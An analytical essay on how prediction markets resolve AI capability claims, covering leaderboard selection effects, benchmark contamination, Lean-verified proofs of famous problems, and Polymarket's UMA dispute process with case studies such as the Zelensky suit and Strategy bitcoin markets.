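Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that LMArena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best one. They counted 27 that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, which can be enough to change which model ranks first.

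LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions and replied that companies could choose how many versions to submit. Some of the advantage should fade, because a version that scored well by luck will drop as it collects new votes. But a version that suits voters' tastes will keep its lead, even if it is no better at anything else.

Meta advertised second place on LMArena for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had earned that rank with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Either version would have counted under a contract that depends only on which company owns the leading model.

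### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the research group that had questioned what the olympiad gold measured. A program can check the answers, and the problems range from undergraduate level (Tier 1) to research level (Tier 4). In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

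Both scores could be right. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better internal setup or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model before releasing it. A market on whether o3 would reach 25% would have resolved to Yes based on OpenAI's announcement and to No based on Epoch AI's test of the public model.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this until the o3 announcement. Epoch AI said it should have been more open, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It has since disclosed the arrangement, withheld some problems from OpenAI and published results from its own tests. With these changes, the benchmark is a much better resolution source than a developer's announcement, though traders still have to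 trust that OpenAI kept its agreement not to train on the material.

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) uses the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. When the market's creator wrote the rules in December 2025, the best scores were 40.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 18.8% on Tier 4. By June 2026, traders saw about a 99% chance that both would pass 80% that year, so a contract on that threshold had stopped being informative about AI within six months.

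### Time horizons, indexes and revisions

The same Manifold market includes questions on METR's time horizons. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the models' success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. In June 2026, traders put a 96% chance on this figure exceeding 20 hours by the end of the year.

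The creator specified the 50% success rate, which matters because METR also publishes an 80% horizon that is several times shorter. A trader pointed out that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had switched to the 80% figure for its own predictions. Even at a fixed success rate, the estimates are rough. In November 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. A contract with a 4-hour threshold would have paid out even though the interval included values well below 4 hours.

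Scores can also change after publication. METR updates its tasks and re-estimates older models' scores. The Manifold market also uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and can change when Epoch AI adds a test. The market's rules cover changing values for some questions but not others. For the stock-market questions, a company must be ahead of the S&P 500 at the end of the year, so a temporary lead does not count. For the question on Metaculus's date for general AI, one early enough estimate at any time in 2026 is enough. The rules for the time horizon and the index don't specify whether a score still counts if METR or Epoch AI later lowers it. The creator has promised to use "best judgement" where the rules are ambiguous, so a person would have to decide.

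People can also misread a simple fact. The creator of a question on whether ChatGPT's free tier would keep GPT-4o believed the model was still there because it appeared in the creator's own account. After a trader objected, the creator discovered that the account was a paid one and resolved the question to No.

### What a score can miss

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems drawn from real open-source projects. A model passes a problem if its code change passes the project's tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having programmers screen out bad problems, and for more than a year AI companies quoted scores on it whenever they released a coding model. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited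 rejected correct solutions.

In the price formula, the leaked problems raise f, the chance of a Yes when the claim is false, and the faulty tests lower s, the chance of a Yes when it is true. Together they can have a worse effect, which is that a Yes requires memorised answers. Suppose 10% of the tests reject any correct solution except the one that the project's own programmers wrote. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score 90%, so a contract that required 95% would pay only if a model had memorised some of them.

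Like the stand-in tests for general AI, even a clean benchmark covers less than the claim people usually care about. SWE-bench Verified problems come with a description and a test for success, but a working programmer has to find out what the customer wants and maintain the code for years. A score is good evidence about similar problems under similar conditions. Concluding that AI can do a programmer's job takes a separate argument, which no resolution source can supply.

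Epoch AI also has a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, whose answers can't leak because nobody has them. In June 2026, Manifold's traders gave AI a 74% chance of solving, by the end of the year, one that Epoch AI rates as a "solid result". Somebody must still check any new proof, and a growing number of mathematicians use computers to do this.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians have been able to check proofs by computer with Lean since 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that they rewrite a proof as code, which spares them much of the repeated checking by hand. A small core program accepts the code only if every step follows from the axioms or from results Lean has already checked. Many of those results come from Mathlib, a large shared library.

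A computer-checked proof is close to an ideal resolution source, because anyone can run the check and the author's reputation doesn't matter. Verification can also be quick. Willison quotes OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, in which AI agents found a solution in about 88 hours and needed 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mathematicians have begun to use Lean code as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a readable explanation. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

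The program checks whether a statement has been proved, but not whether it is the statement people care about. Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025) let traders bet on how an earlier claim by the AI researcher David Budden would turn out. In this small market, traders gave a 24% chance that the code would prove the wrong statement, compared with 3% that it would exploit a bug in Lean itself. They gave a 31% chance that it would rely on unproved assumptions and a 2% chance that the proof was right.

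Unproved assumptions are easy to find. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and it can list every axiom that a proof uses. The native_decide command, which trusts the result of running a program, also adds an axiom. The creator first ruled that a wrong statement would take priority over a missing step, since someone who proves the wrong thing has not attempted the problem. A trader objected that once people find a forbidden axiom, nobody bothers to read the statement. The trader said everyone had agreed that one of Budden's earlier files was invalid, but no one seemed to have checked whether it stated the right problem. Another trader then found that it described the fluid with functions of a single number rather than of a point in three-dimensional space. The creator settled on "incomplete proof" for cases where nobody had checked the statement.

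Mathematicians have already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. In ordinary language, wherever the zeta function equals zero, the input has real part one half, apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. The formal statement also excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean has to assign one. A collection of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics uses the same Mathlib statement and leaves the proof as "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Nobody wrote the statement to suit a particular proof, and specialists had time to find mistakes in it.

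A program called comparator does the remaining comparison by checking that the submitted proof matches a trusted file with the statement and a list of permitted axioms. A market could name the trusted file in its criteria before anyone claims a proof, so that settling it would only require running the program. It could also name a public registry such as Palomar, a list of Lean-verified mathematics mentioned in news from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

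### A valid proof of something else

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a result on the distribution of prime numbers, with a Lean proof that passed comparator. The result came from an unsuccessful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American ran an article headlined *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. A hurried resolver could have seen "Riemann", "Claude" and "verified in Lean" in one announcement and paid out on Yes three months too early.

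The real proof came on November 20, in 17 million lines of Lean code that took hours to check. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative announced their "full confidence" in it a day later. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) follows Jennifer Nielsen, a physics student who said on the first day that she had found a possibly fatal flaw and still insisted after the announcement that the code did not prove the hypothesis. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated her claim, and Singal thinks a Polymarket post about it may have moved prices a little. A market that relied on the code and the agreed Mathlib statement could have settled despite her claim, without waiting for all public objections to end.

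Lean cannot verify the other half of an AI capability claim, that an AI found the proof, because the code doesn't record how much guidance the model had. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Levent Alpöge wrote that he had led the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. His account may be accurate, but the evidence is his word, and a market that distinguishes "AI" from "human-AI collaboration" depends on it.

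### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). Suppose Polymarket had offered a contract on a problem that one of the three claimed to solve, and the criteria had required only a published proof. A trader could have proposed Yes on the afternoon of the release. If nobody had challenged the proposal within a two-hour window, the winners would have been paid before OpenAI withdrew the paper.

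Three out of 722 is an error rate of only 0.4%, but it includes only the errors people found within a day. According to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. For the rest, a resolver would have had to rely on OpenAI or specialists, who could hardly have read hundreds of new papers before the window closed. A sign error is the sort of mistake that Lean catches once somebody has translated the argument into Lean code.

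A market is less likely to settle on a flawed proof if it waits before resolving. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* stays open for a long time after a claimed proof to allow for disputes, and it requires most mathematicians to accept the result. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* counts only proofs made public before 2027, but its end date can move while the validity of one is uncertain. The second rule is better because it separates the deadline for publishing a proof from the deadline for confirming it, and AI questions need both.

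### Who would announce the Riemann proof

A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the hypothesis around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their numbers, so the date they really expected was probably somewhat earlier. The rules of the markets that already existed on famous problems specified very different sources for deciding the outcome.

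| Market | Evidence that counts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, next Millennium Prize | An official award by the Clay Institute | No award, so nothing to pay on |
| Polymarket, a Millennium problem solved by end of 2025 | A Clay award, or a Clay announcement that a problem has been solved | Ended before the proof, so its rules gave No |
| Manifold, human or AI by 2028 | Peer review, a prestigious journal and leading experts | Waiting for a journal |
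| Manifold, AI writes the proof by end of 2025 | A model writes out a correct proof | Ended before the proof, so its rules gave No |
| Manifold, OpenAI first before 2027 | Strong evidence that OpenAI published the first valid proof | Anthropic's proof came first, so its rules point to No |

In the fourth market, Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, a trader asked whether it would count if a human proved the hypothesis and a model then reproduced the paper word for word. The creator said yes. Under that rule, the market could have resolved to Yes without any AI doing new mathematics.

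Polymarket's 2025 contract would have caused an argument if it had run a year longer. Under its terms, which are on Struct, an announcement by the Clay Institute that a problem had been solved was enough, even without a prize. On December 4, 2026, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed Alpöge's announcement that a proof had been "found and formally verified". Yes holders could argue that the institute had accepted the proof, while No holders could answer that it had only praised an announcement and still expected a long struggle for "rigorous human understanding". The No reading is better, but a vote among token holders might have gone either way.

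Kalshi's contract avoids this by requiring the award itself. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution must appear in a suitable publication, and at least two years must then pass before the institute considers it for a prize. An award before 2028 would need a paper published before 2026, earlier than either the Riemann or the Navier–Stokes proof. Solflare has listed "Before 2028" at 13 cents and "Before 2029" at 33. The 2028 contract can hardly pay unless the institute changes its rules. Only the institute can do that, and on December 4 it defended its "unhurried" evaluation. For the 2029 contract to pay, a solution would have to be published by the end of 2026, and the institute would then have to decide very quickly.

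The Navier–Stokes result may raise another dispute, because Solflare's copy of the Kalshi rules requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". OpenAI's agents showed that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a point where the solution breaks down. Someone who thinks of the problem as proving that smooth solutions always exist would call that a counterexample. But the Clay Institute's official description accepts a proof of breakdown as a full solution, and its prize rules allow an award for an answer in either direction. If the institute pays OpenAI, Kalshi should resolve to Yes, because the proof establishes one of the statements that the institute originally set out. A trader holding No could still cite the phrase about counterexamples.

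The Riemann proof also changed prices on other open problems. One is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within a week, the real-money price of a bet that it would be resolved before 2028 rose from about 5 cents to more than 50. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low but the jump was an overreaction. The same traders gave a 16% chance that it would be resolved before 2027, which was then 37 days away. He thought that was too high because the result would also have to be verified. A proof could be checked in Lean within 37 days, but a journal would almost certainly take longer to review it.

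## How disputed markets are decided, and how often disputes occur

Someone has to report what a contract's named source shows, and traders who stand to lose money may object. On Polymarket, they can challenge a proposed answer and eventually force a vote, while on Kalshi the exchange decides. Traders challenge only about one in 320 Polymarket resolutions, but disputed markets are much larger than average.

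### From proposal to payout on Polymarket

Suppose a contract pays Yes if an AI system scores 90% on a named test by year's end, and in December a company announces a score of 91%. Somebody still has to post the usual $750 bond and propose Yes. If nobody objects within two hours, the contract resolves to Yes and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

The reward for a successful proposal is only about $2, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. Someone who proposes just for the reward risks $750 to earn it, and needs 99.7% of their proposals to succeed to break even. That risk is reasonable for football scores, but hardly anyone would take it for a disputed AI score except a trader who already holds Yes shares and wants the payout.

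Polymarket now restricts who can propose outcomes in some markets, although its documentation describes proposing as open to anyone. In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed that UMA's token holders approve a version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to limit a market to approved proposers. To qualify under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, a proposer must have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with over 95% of them correct. Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, keeps the list.

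According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of the proposer whitelist, compared with August. The mix of markets may also have changed, but the drops are so large that the whitelist probably caused most of them. Many mistakes had come from newcomers racing against automated proposers. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* says that programs handle the easy markets, such as temperatures and final scores, and leave the difficult ones to people.

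A trader who thinks the company's 91% should not count, perhaps because it reported the best of many attempts, can challenge the proposal by matching the bond. Anyone may do this, even in markets with approved proposers. A successful challenger gains half the proposer's bond, or $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750, so challenging only for the bounty is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above two thirds. A trader who would also make $10,000 on shares if the answer were overturned needs only a 7% chance, and one who would make $200 needs about 57%. Large markets will therefore attract challenges on weak grounds, while in small ones a wrong answer may stand because challenging it is not worth the risk of losing the bond.

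The two-hour challenge period may now be only a minimum. In January 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited new code for the oracle. Under this code, only approved addresses can finalise a result, and traders can challenge the proposal until one of those addresses does so.

When a proposed answer is first challenged, the oracle opens a new request, and somebody has to propose an answer again. Token holders still vote on the challenged answer, but the market follows the new round instead of their vote, according to OpenZeppelin's July 2026 audit of the code that links UMA to Polymarket's new contracts. If nobody challenges the second proposal, it stands.

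If somebody does, both sides argue on UMA's Discord server for one or two days, and then token holders vote. According to UMA's *FAQs*, voters have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 to reveal them, so that nobody can copy anyone else. They can choose Yes, No, "unknown", which splits the payout equally, or "too early". "Too early" means the proposer answered before the outcome was known, even if the answer later proves right. UMA's example is someone who names the Super Bowl winner five minutes before the game ends. After a "too early" ruling, the oracle can open yet another round, and OpenZeppelin noted that the code sets no limit on how long this can continue.

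A decision needs votes from at least 5 million tokens, and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. If holders of 80% of the staked tokens vote, about 81% of the votes must agree. If too few agree, the vote moves to the next round. UMA's *DVM 2.0* allows a vote to be deleted after it has moved on four times.

Voters who back a losing answer or fail to vote lose 0.1% of their stake ($100 on a stake of $100,000), which the voters who backed the winning answer share. UMA expects voters who can't see each other's choices to settle on the truth, because each expects the others to do so. That works for a football score, but if the rules for an AI test don't mention repeated attempts, the safest vote is the reading other voters are likely to adopt, which may come from an older ruling or a note from Polymarket. No higher authority checks the result. As *The Oracle Is Not Enough* points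 out, the winning vote defines the correct answer in this kind of system.

That may change. OpenZeppelin's January audit also covered code for a "dispute router", which would let a small council make a final ruling on a dispute before token holders vote. The audit is not evidence that UMA has started using the council.

### Kalshi's in-house decisions

Kalshi has no bonds or token votes. It handles disputes inside the exchange, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Polymarket now has a regulated US exchange too, but its international markets, including the two discussed below, use UMA.

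*The Oracle Is Not Enough* rates decisions by an exchange as better protected against manipulation than a token vote, but more expensive because staff must attend to every market. This rating assumes that the exchange is honest and competent. Kalshi traders know who will decide and which regulator oversees that decision-maker, while Polymarket traders can force a public vote among strangers. Under either system, someone still has to choose between two readings of the same rules, and the platforms differed over Cardi B's halftime show because of such a choice.

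Kalshi's markets have no equivalent of a Polymarket dispute, because nobody on Kalshi posts a bond to challenge an answer. The figures that follow cover only Polymarket and UMA.

### How often traders challenge a resolution

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 802,863 Polymarket markets that opened between January 2023 and May 2026 and have since resolved. Challenge logs exist for 529,408 of them, and traders challenged the proposed answer in 1,634 of those, or 0.31%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports a similar rate in an earlier count, with 558 disputes among 140,582 markets by October 2025, or 0.40%.

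Disputed markets accounted for 5.8% of all trading volume in the full sample, and 8.6% among the markets with a log. By the second figure, the average disputed market had about 28 times the volume of the average market. This is partly because more people have money at stake in a large market, so a challenge is more likely to be worth the bond. Disputes also attract trading while traders wait for the decision, so these percentages overstate how much money was at risk before the dispute began.

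Most challenges that reach a vote are about timing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026:

| Decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 54% |
| Yes | 823 | 25% |
| No | 640 | 19% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% |

Mahrous and Di Pietro's data contain more votes than disputed markets, probably because a market that traders challenge twice can produce two votes, and because a third of the markets have no log. Even among votes that were not "too early", only about 4% were "unknown". This low share should not reassure anyone trading on an unclear question, because voters lose money if they are in the minority and so have a reason to agree on Yes or No even when the evidence supports neither.

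The Defiant reported that by June 2026 traders had disputed more than 1,150 markets that year, already more than in all of 2025. But the number of markets grew even faster. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample, about 597,000 markets opened in the first five months of 2026, compared with 189,000 in all of 2025. The rising number of disputes therefore doesn't show that a typical market has become more likely to be disputed.

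Dispute rates vary a great deal with the kind of evidence that settles the market.

| What settles the market | Markets | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No source that the researchers could identify | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

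The entertainment figure comes from only 18 disputes and could easily be very different in another sample. The general pattern is more reliable. Sources that publish a number lead to fewer disputes than sources somebody has to interpret. The dispute rate was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word.

### Wording and the risk of a dispute

Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested whether a contract's wording is related to disputes. They compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones with the same topic, quarter and type of source. They measured reading difficulty with a standard formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, based on word and sentence length. Each extra year was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. For a market at the average risk, that would raise the chance from 0.31% to about 0.38%.

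Missing sources were more strongly associated with disputes. In a separate analysis that controlled for topic and date, contracts with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute as contracts settled by an automatic feed.

Contracts with a clause for unusual cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. The researchers think writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with at least one, those that covered more cases had lower odds of a dispute, so the higher odds aren't a reason to leave such clauses out. All these figures are associations. Difficult subjects may produce both difficult sentences and more disputes, so rewriting the rules in plainer English might help less than the 23% suggests.

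Wen and colleagues seem to contradict this. They gave four AI models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, with twelve worked examples, and asked which ones had been disputed. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o only 40%. Wen and colleagues concluded that clear wording was not decisive and that disputes arise mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports or delays in official confirmation.

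The poor results don't justify so strong a conclusion. The models saw only twelve examples, while Mahrous and Di Pietro could estimate small differences in risk from hundreds of thousands of past markets. Newer models might also do better. Still, nobody could predict most disputes from the rules. If more than half the votes end in "too early", many disputes begin when someone proposes an answer before a match or a day's weather has finished, and even perfectly clear rules would not have prevented them.

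Wording probably matters most in the smaller group of disputes where everyone knows what happened but disagrees about what to call it. Neither study separated those disputes from the premature proposals. If Mahrous and Di Pietro had done so, the effect of wording might have looked larger.

### Ranking risk and predicting a dispute

Given one disputed and one undisputed market, Mahrous and Di Pietro's statistical model rates the disputed one as more likely to be disputed 78% of the time. The model uses everything known when the market opened, including the topic and type of source as well as the wording.

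But that success rate doesn't make the model good at identifying the markets that traders will dispute. Suppose someone reviews the 5% of the 529,408 markets that the model rates riskiest, or about 26,500 markets. Roughly 1.7% of them, about 450, were disputed, which is more than five times the average rate. The reviewer would read the rules of about 58 undisputed markets for each disputed one, and would still miss 73% of all disputes.

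The best model in Wen and colleagues' test flagged 34% of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. In a set with equal numbers of each, 63% of its flags were correct. That share would be much lower in ordinary markets because disputes are rare, occurring in about 310 of every 100,000. The model would catch 105 of those 310 and raise nearly 20,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 190 would be correct.

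Contracts can be ranked by their risk of dispute, but the ranking can't identify which ones will be disputed. Motor insurers similarly know that new drivers have more accidents, but not which new driver will crash next week. The ranking is still useful to a market venue, because an editor can spend more time on contracts with no named source. A trader in one of those contracts learns that the risk of a dispute is higher than usual, though the contract will still probably resolve without a challenge.

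### Zelensky's suit

In 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30. He had worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers.

Some traders called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit. Others disagreed because it lacked traditional features such as a matching set or a tie. Everyone had seen the same photographs, and no further evidence could have settled the argument. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that someone proposed resolving the market to Yes on July 1, and other traders challenged the proposal. After nine days and several disputes, the market resolved to No. Total volume reached $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the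 market should already have settled.

Traders who lost were furious. One, who posts as Atlantislq, called the ruling the biggest scam in Polymarket's history and argued that the many articles in reputable media calling the outfit a suit amounted to a consensus of credible reporting. The other side had also complained of manipulation when the proposed answer was Yes. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, said there was no evidence that anyone had manipulated the vote, though the concentration of voting tokens made many traders suspicious.

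The best argument for No was consistency. In May, UMA had settled a similar market by deciding that a similar outfit of Zelensky's was not a suit, so anyone who knew about that ruling had good reason to expect No. Still, people who bought Yes because the outfit met a dictionary definition were not foolish. A menswear expert told Wired that it met the technical definition, but that most people would not think of it as a suit.

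*The Oracle Is Not Enough* uses this market as an example of one without a single correct answer, which undermines the idea of penalising voters for being wrong. The lack of a single answer also undermines the price formula, which assumes that a claim is either true or false. Traders could only forecast whether voters would prefer the technical or the everyday meaning. The resolver of Manifold's market on the Riemann hypothesis faces a similar choice, because that market has separate answers for an AI model and for human-AI collaboration.

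### Strategy's bitcoin sale

In 2026 Polymarket listed contracts on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), Michael Saylor's company, would sell any of its large bitcoin holdings by May 31, June 30 or December 31. Under the rules, the answer was Yes if the company sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the contract's title. The main sources of evidence were information from the company and blockchain data, with a consensus of credible reporting as a backup. The rules set no deadline for that evidence to appear.

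In *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, Cross follows a trader known as willo2. A few days before the end of May, willo2 noticed that Microstrategy had moved about $30 million in bitcoin to a wallet at the exchange Coinbase, and bought a small position in Yes for the May contract. On June 1 the company disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins for $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. The market was still open, and Yes rose to 81 cents within hours, and willo2 bought enough to become the largest holder of Yes.

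Polymarket then added a note to the contract, stating that no source had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell to almost zero. Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the market as No. The question went to UMA's token holders, and the final answer was No.

The contracts for June 30 and December 31 resolved to Yes without a dispute, so Polymarket accepted that the company had sold bitcoin. Nobody seriously disputed that the sale took place in May. Holders of Yes in the May contract lost because the company had reported the sale a day too late.

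As with the 2026 olympiad contract, the price now depended almost entirely on s, the chance that the resolver would accept a true claim. Polymarket's note cut s from about 81% to almost zero without changing anyone's view of what the company had done.

Willo2, who reported losing $500,000, argued that if confirmation had to arrive by May 31, Polymarket had no reason to keep trading open on June 1. Another trader, 0xDinosaur, who had paid about $35,000 for Yes shares, objected that a sale date is different from a disclosure date, and that Polymarket should have written the rule differently if it wanted a market on disclosure. The professional trader Domer called the result a scam but blamed UMA's voters and unwritten precedents as well as Polymarket.

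The practical case for No is that a filing published after the deadline shouldn't be able to change the answer. If it could, a No would never be final, because a company might reveal a May sale in August. A cutoff for evidence prevents this, and AI questions need one for the same reason. But this contract's rules didn't include one, and selling bitcoin by May 31 ordinarily means that the sale happens by then. Polymarket added the cutoff after the filing, when people had already traded on the original wording, and in doing so it broke its own policy on clarifications or came very close.

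The Defiant reported that Polymarket can't override a UMA vote, so in principle token holders could have rejected Polymarket's note. But each of them had to guess how the others would vote, and the published note made No the obvious guess. Traders complained that the note had effectively made the decision.

Reports of the market's size range from more than $60 million in The Defiant to $175.2 million in Cross's article. In July 2026 two traders sued Polymarket over the ruling, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026). Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported that the traders also allege that the resolution process is open to manipulation.

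Since then, other large markets have stalled over a single word or source. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) reports on a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace deal the contract required. In early December, according to *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (EconoTimes, 2026), traders challenged two proposed Yes resolutions in a market on whether anyone had moved bitcoin from wallets that the company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto.

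### Why the average says little about contested science

The dispute rate of 0.31% is low, but most of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample were routine. Of the 802,863 markets, 343,098 were bets on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall in 15 minutes. Together with markets on sports match totals, daily temperatures and tennis games, these made up 60% of the sample. Crypto and finance, sports, video-game contests, weather, and politics and media accounted for 92%. The other 8% would include most questions about science.

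An average like this can hide a high dispute rate among a few contracts. Suppose 1% of contracts concern contested claims, and traders dispute one in five of them. If traders dispute 0.11% of the rest, the overall rate is still 0.31%. The average alone can neither establish nor rule out a 20% rate for contested claims. To measure that rate, someone would have to pick contracts on contested claims when they open and follow all of them until they settle.

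The dispute rate affects how to interpret a price. If a coin toss decided each dispute, a contract on a claim that everyone knew to be true would sell for 99.8 cents at a dispute rate of 0.31%, but for 90 cents at 20%. The two LessWrong readers who disagreed widely about how common ambiguity is could both be right, because one was describing all of Polymarket and the other only AI questions.

A count of disputes also misses wrong rulings that nobody challenges. Most traders in Polymarket's small contract on the 2026 olympiad will have too little at stake to risk a $750 bond, even if its resolution is doubtful. Many markets on scientific questions are this small, so they could produce few disputes and still be unreliable. Voting can also produce a wrong answer, as it did in March 2025, when token holders accepted a false Yes on a Ukrainian minerals deal.

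Even the "too early" ruling, which is harmless in sport, is harder to apply to science. A football match ends at a known time, and a proposer who was five minutes early can try again. On the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, a voter could reasonably have answered "too early" to any proposal based on them, but no event comparable to the end of a match would have shown when that answer stopped being right.

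## Who gains from influencing the decision

When a contract looks almost certain to resolve to No, its Yes shares are cheap. A million of them at 3 cents cost $30,000 and pay $1 million if somebody gets the resolver to rule Yes. The buyer needs only a 3% chance of success to break even. If influencing the ruling costs another $100,000, the break-even chance rises to 13%.

Real purchases cost more, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers. At an average price of 10 cents, the same million shares cost $100,000. Winnings are also limited to what traders on the other side have staked. Polymarket's tiny contract on the 2026 olympiad could never cover the cost of an expensive fraud, but a contract with millions of dollars in open interest could.

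Holders of No lose as much from a wrong Yes ruling as holders of Yes gain, so they have a reason to prevent it. But if a thousand people hold a thousand No shares each, nobody has more than $1,000 to protect, and everyone can leave the work to somebody else. Traders who expect manipulation to succeed now and then will pay a little more for Yes, so a price of 3 cents can reflect a small chance that the claim is true or a small chance that the resolver will wrongly rule Yes.

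### Voters with bets of their own

The UMA token holders who vote on Polymarket's disputes can also trade in the markets they rule on. In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records of trades and votes linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In most disputes, the ten largest wallets controlled more than half of the votes. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that in more than 300 disputes over the past year, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

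Barron's found such conflicts much more often. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had decided over four months. In 36 of them (72%), voters had active bets on the market, and every one of those votes matched the bet. The gap between 72% and one in five is too wide to be chance, so the two publications probably defined a stake differently or covered different periods.

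A vote that matches a bet is weak evidence of dishonesty. Someone who has studied the rules and concluded that the answer is Yes would sensibly buy Yes and vote Yes. After the group UMA.rocks removed him over allegations of market manipulation, a voter known as Scout defended the practice, telling the Journal that the alternative to voters who trade is "morons with no conflict of interest". People with no money in a market have little reason to spend a day reading about a ceasefire. But informed traders can already argue their case on Discord, so UMA could hear what they know without giving them votes.

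Hart Lambur of UMA told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket said voters who back a wrong answer lose part of their stake, which discourages them from voting for the outcome they bet on. It also said only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the past year.

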